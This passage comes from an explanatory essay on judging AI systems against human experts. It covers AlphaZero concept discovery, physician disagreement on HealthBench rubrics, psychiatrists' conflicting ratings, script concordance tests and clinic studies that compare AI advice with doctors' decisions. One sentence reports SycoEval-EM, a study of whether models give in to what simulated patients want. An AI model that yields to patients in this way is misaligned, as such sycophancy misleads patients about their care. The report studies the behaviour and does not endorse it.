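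The paper gives no overall figure for how much of the network's activity the human concepts explain, but they seem to explain little in the later layers. Accuracy typically stops rising by about the tenth layer, so the remaining layers must be used to choose moves or to compute something that isn't among the human concepts. When the team broke the activity into components without using any list of concepts, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

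AlphaZero's match with Stockfish's formula for threats improved during training, then got worse as the program became stronger. Material also became harder to predict from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. Someone who judged the program by how closely its later layers matched these formulas might therefore have preferred a weaker version. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in deeper layers.

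McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a half-finished exchange of queens, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the capture. The scores differed because the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently, and neither had made a mistake.

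### Extracting concepts from the program's search

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody had defined. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. Choosing the right move in these positions therefore probably depends on something the program learned late in training.

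In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the network's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. The method looks for a vector *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

The vector then represents something that is at least as strong in the preferred plan as in the rejected one at every step. Reversing the inequality finds something the preferred plan avoids. The team compared each preferred line with several rejected ones to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless vector.

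Many of the vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them in two ways. The first filter tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. Before training, this student chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more when trained on these positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

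The second filter tested for novelty. The team recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from grandmasters' games and from its own, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* of these patterns:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

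The novelty score measures what appears in grandmasters' games, which may differ from what grandmasters know. If players understand an idea but rarely get to use it because their opponents avoid it, the idea could count as new. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective and say the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

### Four grandmasters

The team then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

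| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

(The paper prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports and the number of puzzles it describes both fit 7 of 16.)

Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, looks too small. With these results, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero. The results for different concepts also aren't fully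 independent, because they come from only four people.

The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved because they learned to distrust the obvious move, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They controlled for general improvement in the student networks by training some on random positions. They could have added a similar control for the grandmasters by including puzzles on an unstudied concept in the final test. If the players had improved just as much on those puzzles, the specific concepts could not explain the gain.

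Each player studied different concepts, so we also can't tell whether a small gain means the concepts were difficult or the player had less to learn.

The scoring is also flawed because it measures agreement with AlphaZero. The program is a better reference standard than a weaker human, but a position can have two good moves. When McGrath and colleagues trained the network four times, two versions strongly preferred the Berlin defence as a reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, and the other two strongly preferred a different reply. Many players now consider the two replies equally good, but for years they thought the Berlin slightly worse. Experts from that time would have marked two of the four networks wrong.

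A grandmaster who found a good alternative to AlphaZero's move would also have been marked wrong. Schut and colleagues could have reduced this problem by using the program to estimate how much worse each player's move was than AlphaZero's. Other researchers can't do this because the individual answers were kept private.

### What the players learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra bishop move, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

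The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of the four new ones afterwards. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas new or unnatural, and found many of the positions very complicated. Even after seeing the solution, one described a plan as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

These comments show that the players appreciated the moves, but not that they had all formed the same concept. Schut and colleagues say that what the examples of a concept have in common may be unclear, and that their own descriptions may miss part of the concept. A player could therefore learn to find more of AlphaZero's moves without anyone being able to say what the player had learned.

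### Teachability as a test

If people who study a model's examples can then solve new cases, and a suitable control group can't, the first group has learned something usable from the model. This is stronger evidence than a plausible name for a feature. It doesn't show that the concept is correct, though, because people can learn mistakes too. A doctor could learn to recognise the clinic where an X-ray was taken and use it to predict pain, as the knee network might. The student networks were trained to copy AlphaZero's moves, so they would have learned its mistakes as readily as its good moves.

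Failure to teach a concept is even harder to interpret. In *Beyond Human Perception* (2018), Yune, Lee and colleagues trained a network to tell a person's sex from an X-ray of the hand and wrist. It was right on 95.9% of 1,531 test images. Two radiologists tried the task on 50 images that the network had classified correctly with full confidence. They then studied at least 70 other images, which were labelled by sex and had heat maps showing which areas had influenced the network, and repeated the test.

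| | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 15 years' experience | 58% | 58% |
| Radiologist in training | 46% | 42% |

Neither radiologist found a consistent pattern, but the network's accuracy shows that the images contain information about sex. The heat maps may have been a poor way to teach the differences, because they show where to look but not what to look for. Yune and colleagues cite an earlier method that reached 91% accuracy in adults with eight bone measurements. People may therefore be able to use some of the differences by measuring them, even if they can't see them at a glance.

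Similarly, eye doctors knew of no reliable way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina when a network did so in 2018, with an AUC of 0.97. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* has since come close, with an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from a separate eye clinic but was 85.4% on the healthy eyes among them, so most of the drop seems to come from eye disease rather than the change of clinic.

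*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* notes that heat maps have not revealed which features the networks use, and compares the problem to understanding a chess program's moves. Researchers have made more progress by starting with features people can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a statistical model that identified the sex of young adults from such features, with an AUC of 0.78. In women, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) tended to be more oval, one artery ran closer to the centre of the retina, and the photographs had more green and blue.

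Doctors could learn to look for these signs, but each is only a tendency, and the measurements seem to capture only part of what the networks use. Researchers could test doctors' accuracy before and after this training, as in the chess study. They could also score the doctors' answers against patients' records, whereas the chess study scored answers against the model's own.

### What chess has that medicine often lacks

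Everyone agrees on what counts as a win in chess, whereas studies of prostate cancer may measure recurrence or death and can define recurrence in different ways. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to check whether a new concept is useful in chess than in medicine.

Researchers can also repeat a chess position as often as they like. To compare the grandmaster's bishop move with AlphaZero's, they could have a strong program play a thousand games from the position after each move. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so comparing two treatments requires many patients and often takes years.

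A chess player can also use the program to see what would happen after any move. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but couldn't try their own moves against it, and Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future studies. The knee network gives a doctor a score and a heat map, but no consequences to examine. People judging stronger language models also often lack a decisive result to check against.

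Even in chess, the result of a game tests the moves, not the explanation for them. A player might find AlphaZero's bishop move for the wrong reason and still win. Schut and colleagues also tested the grandmasters only on puzzles, so we don't know whether the lessons helped them win games.

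## Written medical answers: when doctors disagree about what a good answer is

Researchers can test a chess program's advice against the results of games, without asking a grandmaster, but they rarely find out what happened to someone who asked a chatbot about chest pain. They usually ask doctors whether the answer was good, and the doctors often disagree. The doctors have no fixed list of grades or diagnoses to choose from. They also weigh accuracy, kindness and precision differently, and an answer can have some of these qualities but lack others.

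### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models handle conversations about health. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. Each of its 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, a list of things a good answer should or should not contain. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria.

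Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is then

score = points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and subtracts 8 for recommending a dangerous drug. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the drug scores 10 − 8 = 2 out of a possible 15 points, or 13%.

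A rubric replaces one vague question with many narrower ones, which should make grading more consistent. But physicians still had to decide which items to include in each rubric and how many points each item was worth, and other physicians might have decided differently.

### Checking the grader

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI compared it with physicians' judgements on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas later analysed these 60,896 judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two judgements, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

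The physicians judged a criterion to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician about as often as a second physician would. At these rates, kappa between two physicians is only about 0.36.

OpenAI used macro F1, which is harder to inflate in this way because it averages two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria physicians call met and one for those they call unmet. The grader that marks every criterion as met gets 0.87 on the first and 0 on the second, for a macro F1 of about 0.43. Two physicians with the rates above would score about 0.68 against each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, so it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

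Borgohain and Mariathas also report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians. This must be a different measure from the share of cases on which physicians agreed, because that was 77.5% overall. The range may describe the macro F1 results, since macro F1 between physicians had a similar range across themes, from 0.57 to 0.73.

They argue that disagreement among physicians limits how high the grader can score. It makes high scores less likely, but Richie and colleagues showed that it doesn't set a ceiling. A more serious limitation is that the check covers only the 34 shared criteria, while most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation.

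Other medical benchmarks report similar results. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three clinical experts graded 108 answers. Pairs of experts agreed on 69% to 78% of judgements, depending on the type of criterion, and a model used as a judge agreed with the experts about as often. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of models matched the scores of one panel of doctors more closely than a second panel did, on every measure. However, agreement between the two panels was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.15 for the list of alternative diagnoses.

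How much doctors disagree about written answers depends partly on what they have to decide, and they can agree very well when the question is narrow enough. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models in simulated emergency visits gave in to what a patient wanted. Two physicians judged 95 of the conversations and agreed on whether the model had given in with a kappa of 0.94. Both agreed equally well with a panel of three models.

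### Physicians against the models

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers, sometimes after seeing answers from models. The physicians could improve on the answers of models from September 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025. HTN quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its models "already outperform experts" at writing responses to the benchmark's examples.

This comparison measures how well an answer satisfies the rubric. A physician who cuts four sentences from a model's answer because a frightened patient won't read them may lose points for every fact removed. The cut might still help the patient, but the score would reflect that only if the rubric rewarded brevity. The result does show that physicians did not improve the answers by the standard other physicians had written.

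Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. The table gives percentages from a chart OpenAI published. HealthBench Hard is a subset of difficult conversations.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |

Later scores are harder to interpret. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists a score of 31.1 on HealthBench Hard for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, slightly below o3's. The lower score is unlikely to reflect less medical knowledge. The newer model's answers averaged only 1,751 characters, and a short answer has less room to meet a long list of criteria. Adjusted for length, its score was 33.1.

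The current successor is *HealthBench Professional*, which Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2026. It covers three kinds of work that clinicians bring to a chatbot: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds, which OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) presents as a reason to trust the benchmark. The rounds probably removed careless criteria, but the finished rubric, like the retina specialists' consensus grades, doesn't show where the physicians disagreed.

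The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians in the comparison had unlimited time and could use the web. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The highest score it listed in May 2026 was 62.7, for a system called MDIA.

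OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its own models, which should have lowered those models' scores relative to the physicians'. But the grader was a version of GPT-5.4, which may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Physicians could test for this by regrading a sample of both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out why physicians disagreed on the original benchmark. They modelled each judgement (1 for met, 0 for not met) as

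judgement = average + physician + criterion + remainder

The physician term is high for lenient graders, and the criterion term is high for criteria that most answers meet. The table shows how much of the variation in the judgements each term explains.

| Term | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that few of them were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so better screening of graders would do little to reduce disagreement.

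They interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, but it must also contain real differences between answers, because the equation has no term for the answer itself. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, the physicians may all agree on which one meets the criterion, but that difference still ends up in the remainder.

We can use the disagreement rate to estimate roughly how much of the remainder comes from disagreement between physicians. With two judgements per case, disagreement adds about half of its 22.5% rate to the variance, which is 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or about 62%. Differences in how strict the graders are account for 2.4 percentage points of that, so about 60 of the remainder's 82 points come from disagreement. The other 22 come from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

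Several things could produce those 60 points. An answer may partly meet a criterion, so one physician gives credit for a vague warning and another doesn't. Physicians may also imagine different patients when a conversation leaves out details. The same physician might also judge the same case differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread slides of atypia repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged a case twice, so we can't tell from the data whether a judgment was a physician's settled view of the case or a passing one.

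### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The clearest clue comes from other physicians' labels on some of the conversations. These physicians distinguished reducible uncertainty, where the user had left out relevant information or phrased the question ambiguously, from purely medical uncertainty, which more information about the patient would not have removed.

| Type of conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
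|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing or ambiguous information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (0.28/0.72 divided by 0.132/0.868). Medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, but the data can't rule out an increase in the odds of up to 25%.

Inconclusive photographs did divide the experts in the dermatology studies, but those experts had to name a disease. The HealthBench physicians had to judge an answer, and they can all agree that a good answer should mention when the evidence on a treatment is mixed. But when the user hasn't given an age or a list of medicines, physicians have to decide whether the model should have asked for them or given general advice, which is partly a matter of taste.

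The criteria may also explain part of the difference. Physicians disagreed about whether an answer sought enough context in 30.0% of cases, but about whether it expressed the right amount of doubt in only 19.2%. Borgohain and Mariathas don't appear to have compared the types of conversation on the same criteria. It may be harder to grade whether an answer sought enough context, even when the conversation itself is no harder to answer.

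They note that these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of it would remain even if benchmarks filled the gaps in their conversations. The 3% figure makes the effect look smaller than it is, because with only two votes per case, whether the votes split is largely chance, even when the exact odds are known. A factor that raises the disagreement rate from 13% to 28% can't explain much more than 3% of the variation in such data.

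But real patients leave things out, and a benchmark that always supplied the missing details would no longer test whether a model asks for them.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. Features such as answer length gave an AUC of 0.58, and a representation of the full text did no better than chance. Raghu and colleagues had reached 0.78 for retinal photographs. A benchmark of written answers therefore can't yet rely on software to choose the cases that need more graders.

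### Three psychiatrists with three standards

HealthBench has so many graders, and so few judgements on each case, that individual points of view are hard to see. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, instead had three psychiatrists rate the same 360 answers to invented mental-health questions, and then interviewed the psychiatrists. The answers came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session practising with the scales together, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and possible harm.

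Agreement was poor on every factor. The team measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Ratings differed most for answers about hallucinations and suicide, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, and least for answers about attention deficit disorder, at 0.46.

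The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8, and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. In the interviews, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Few answers contained one, and C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

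Psychiatrist A might rate an answer's boundaries 4, thinking they are good enough, while psychiatrist C rates them 2, thinking the answer omits something essential. The average of 3 suggests that the boundaries are mediocre, which neither psychiatrist believes. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that no psychiatrist holds, and that a model trained on the averages would learn that standard.

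Averaging is less of a problem when one rater is only stricter than another. If C always gave two points less than A, the average would still put the answers in the right order. But on boundaries, C gave nearly every answer the same score, so the order comes almost entirely from the other two psychiatrists' scores. C's requirement lowers the average, but developers can't tell from the average what is missing.

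The psychiatrists also had different overall priorities. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would end the conversation. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. These priorities fit many of the scores, but the psychiatrists described them only after rating the answers, so they may partly have been explaining their scores in hindsight.

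Some of the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. A negative alpha can also arise when one rater scores everything higher than another, as happened here. Jafari and colleagues also say that C considered the answers unusually harmful, because C's average harm scores were above 4.7. But they define 5 as the best score on every factor, so these scores mean that C considered the answers almost harmless.

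Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped, since one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible position. But the retina specialists described earlier settled similar differences by agreeing on more precise definitions. A developer could decide that every answer about mental health must include a reminder, and psychiatrists could probably agree on whether it was there, just as the physicians in *SycoEval-EM* agreed on whether a model had given in. This would make the ratings reliable, but it wouldn't show that the reminder helps anyone. That would require an outcome check, such as comparing how many users seek help when answers include the reminder and when they don't.

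Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their approach before rating, and that researchers report agreement separately for each factor. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for a model to act more cautiously or for a person to review the case. Their evidence comes from only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each approach is.

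### Comparing explanations of a model

Doctors also judge texts that explain how a medical model reached its prediction. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict outcomes such as death. They built a sparse autoencoder whose features each cover a few measurements over a limited period. For example, one feature responds to rising levels of two waste products in the blood, and a language model labelled it as progressive kidney injury.

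The team then had a language model write two explanations for each of 50 patients, one using the named features and the other using a list of the individual measurements that had most influenced the prediction. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, judged which explanation identified clinical concepts better, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which represented the model's analysis more faithfully. They could also call a tie.

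| Question | Majority for named features | Majority for measurements | Tie | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The specialists clearly preferred the named features on the first question, yet they agreed on individual patients barely more than by chance. Both findings can be true. If each specialist prefers the named features for about three-quarters of the patients, but not the same three-quarters as the other specialists, the majority will usually favour the named features and kappa will be close to zero. The study is therefore good evidence of a general preference, but it provides little evidence about which explanation is better for a particular patient.

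Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the low agreement to ties. One specialist called a tie on 45 of the 50 faithfulness comparisons, while another never did. The researchers point out that when two specialists both chose a side on clinical concepts, they chose the same side 68% of the time. But that is close to chance, because all four specialists mostly chose the named features, and two of them choosing independently at their usual rates would have agreed about 64% of the time.

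The features' names seem to account for much of the preference. With the names, the features had beaten the measurements 33 to 15. When the team removed the names and had another language model compare the explanations, the features won only 24 to 23, with three ties. A phrase such as "progressive kidney injury" makes an explanation sound more like a doctor's reasoning, even if the prediction for that patient didn't depend on the feature. Faithfulness is the criterion most relevant to whether it did, and the majority verdict on faithfulness was a tie for 42 of the 50 patients.

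### Giving credit for minority answers

Medical schools have long used a type of exam that allows for disagreement among experts. In a script concordance test, each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new piece of information. The candidate says how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the value of the treatment, usually on a five-point scale. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and a candidate's credit for an answer depends on how many of the experts chose it:

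credit = experts who chose the answer / experts who chose the most popular answer

Suppose ten experts consider whether a new symptom makes a blood clot in the lung more likely.

| Answer | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| Less likely | 0 | 0 |
| No change | 3 | 0.6 |
| More likely | 5 | 1 |
| Much more likely | 2 | 0.4 |

The credits work much like soft labels. An eleventh expert who answers like the others would average 0.76 on questions of this kind (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). A candidate who always correctly guesses the most popular answer scores 1, so a model that predicts the panel well can outscore the experts.

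PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises a test of language models that McCoy and colleagues published in 2025. They collected 750 questions from ten sets and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several exams but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

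Training models to reason step by step did not reliably help. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, o1-preview scored 58.5% and GPT-4o scored 63.6%, although o1-preview usually does better on medical exams. The reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often. They also struggled with irrelevant information, which appeared in about 30% of the questions. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated this information as important about 90% of the time.

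The scoring may account for some of the gap. In the example, a model that answers "much more likely" gets 0.4, although it agrees with most of the panel about the direction and may only be using the scale differently. Researchers could check this by merging the two "more likely" answers and the two "less likely" answers, then rescoring the models. A difference in how models use the scale wouldn't explain their mistakes on irrelevant information, because there the models changed their estimates when the experts didn't.

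Guessing also earns a lot of credit, and the credit rises as the experts disagree more. In the example, random guessing averages 0.4, compared with 0.2 when the whole panel gives the same answer. Roberti, Roberti and colleagues (2016), in *Script concordance test in medical schools in Brazil*, found that students who had not yet begun clinical training averaged 51.6% of the maximum score, and those who had begun it averaged 63.4%. A score of 52% or 68% therefore doesn't mean that a model got that share of the questions right.

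Another objection is that the test gives partial credit for mistakes. If three of the ten experts chose "no change" because they misread the question, a candidate who makes the same mistake still earns 0.6. If the panel splits between "more likely" and "less likely", both answers earn credit, though they can't both be correct for the same patient. The scoring treats every expert's answer as reasonable, but the biopsy studies suggest that this is not always true.

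The credits also depend on who sits on the panel. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, examined how much the panellists' experience matters. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* used six language models in place of the experts in a test for 25 medical students. This costs less than recruiting a panel, but a key written by models can't be used to check whether other models reason like doctors.

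*ER-Reason* (2025) avoids partial credit by settling on one answer for each question. Its questions come from real emergency-room notes. Two physicians answered each question independently, and a third decided when they differed. The third physician's choice counts as fully correct, however close the decision was. The paper compares its physicians' agreement to that in an evaluation of diagnoses from emergency notes, where physicians gave exactly the same score 54% of the time.

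Some of these questions have answers that don't depend on a panel's opinion. If hospital records show that a symptom is equally common in similar patients with and without a blood clot, the symptom shouldn't raise the estimated chance of a clot, even if half the experts said it should.

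## Clinics and screening: who is right when the AI and the doctor differ

Hospital records can settle some medical questions without an expert panel, but doctors usually have to act before anyone knows the right answer, and they may disagree with an AI's advice. Researchers have compared doctors and AI by asking other doctors to review the advice, testing both on cases with a known diagnosis, and waiting to see which patients fall ill.

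### Asking other doctors

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examines Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent-care clinic in the United States. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. The AI uses the answers and the patient's medical records to suggest a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then talks to the patient by video and makes the decisions. The study covers 461 visits in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.

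The AI and the physician differed on 199 of the visits (43%). The figure is high partly because any difference counted, including a single extra laboratory test or a different dose. The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and nobody knows how many did. Some may have differed from the AI without seeing its advice, and others may have agreed because they copied it.

Four physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the 262 agreements. Including some agreements avoids the bias of reviewing only disagreements. At least two reviewers rated the AI's advice and the physician's decisions in each case. The table gives their ratings, weighted to represent all 461 visits.

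| Rating | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Reviewers rated the AI higher in 20.8% of visits and the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two tied in the rest. Most of the ties must come from visits where the two agreed. If all the differences in rating came from the 199 disagreements, the AI's advice was rated higher in about 48% of those, the physician's in 26%, and they tied in 26%. In about 5% of all visits, the reviewers rated both as inadequate or potentially harmful, so choosing between them would not have helped those patients.

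The reviewers' final ratings showed good agreement, with an average kappa of 0.756, but many of those ratings came after a discussion. When the first two reviewers differed by more than one level on either the AI or the physician (one saying "optimal" and the other "inadequate", for example), a third joined them and all three discussed the case. This happened in only two of the 85 cases where the AI and the physician agreed, but in 114 of the 199 where they disagreed and the panel was most needed. Zeltzer and colleagues accept that judging the quality of advice was partly subjective.

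The reviewers also knew from the format which advice came from the AI. K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the review. Rewriting both sets of advice in the same format and hiring outside reviewers would have fixed most of these problems.

The rating scale may also favour the AI. "Optimal" meant an appropriate diagnosis and treatment that followed guidelines, and K Health had built rules based on guidelines into the AI. The reviewers made some allowance for context, such as a patient's travel plans. Still, when they preferred the AI, it was usually because the physician had skipped a recommended test, treated without good grounds or departed from a guideline.

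Nearly two-thirds of the AI's net advantage came from urinary symptoms, which accounted for about a fifth of the visits. The AI got the higher rating in 40.8% of those visits and the physician in 9.2%. The figures were 15.9% and 11.7% for respiratory symptoms, and equal for vaginal symptoms. In one of the reviewers' examples, a physician treated a recurrent urinary infection without ordering a urine culture. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that this AI follows guidelines on urinary infections more consistently than the clinic's physicians, but much weaker evidence that it gives better advice in general.

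The physicians did better when patients gave a different account in the video call than in the chat, or when the video showed something that was missed in the chat, such as thrush in the mouth. They also avoided sending some patients to the emergency department unnecessarily.

These results cover only visits in which the AI was confident enough to give advice. The team excluded the 133 visits, out of 639 with complete records, in which it gave none. No one followed up the patients, so a treatment judged "inadequate" counts against whoever recommended it even if it worked.

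### How much the disagreements matter

A different dose and a missed emergency each add one to a count of disagreements, although only the missed emergency is likely to hurt anyone. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) sorted disagreements among experts, and between the experts and an AI system, by how much they mattered. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that doctors often treat for many years, so a patient's records can include hundreds of documents.

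The team wrote 500 questions about 100 patients at a Munich hospital. Some asked for a single fact, such as whether a patient was currently taking a certain drug. Others required several pieces of evidence, such as whether the patient was eligible for a particular therapy. Two of four oncologists answered each question from the records, without seeing each other's answers or the system's.

The two oncologists gave matching answers to 326 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143 and classified them. The team dropped the remaining 31, nearly all because neither oncologist had found a clear answer.

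| Type of disagreement | Share of adjudicated cases |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words | 39.2% |
| A mistake that would not affect treatment | 36.4% |
| Clinically significant | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | 7.0% |
| Only one oncologist gave an answer | 5.6% |
| Different levels of detail | 3.5% |

Only 12 disagreements were serious enough to affect a patient's treatment, so the raw agreement rate of 65% makes these oncologists look much less reliable than they were.

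The AI system used a language model to plan a search of the records, retrieve documents and write an answer. Over ten runs, it matched the reference answers 79.6% of the time on average. The haematologist also classified the 115 answers from one run that differed at least partly from the reference. Of these, 33 were clinically significant errors and 24 were minor ones. In another 39 cases both answers were defensible, and in 11 the system was right and the reference was wrong. An ordinary agreement score would count these 50 answers against the system.

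The effect is largest on the hardest questions. The agreement figures in this table are averages over the ten runs, while the errors come from the single run that the haematologist classified.

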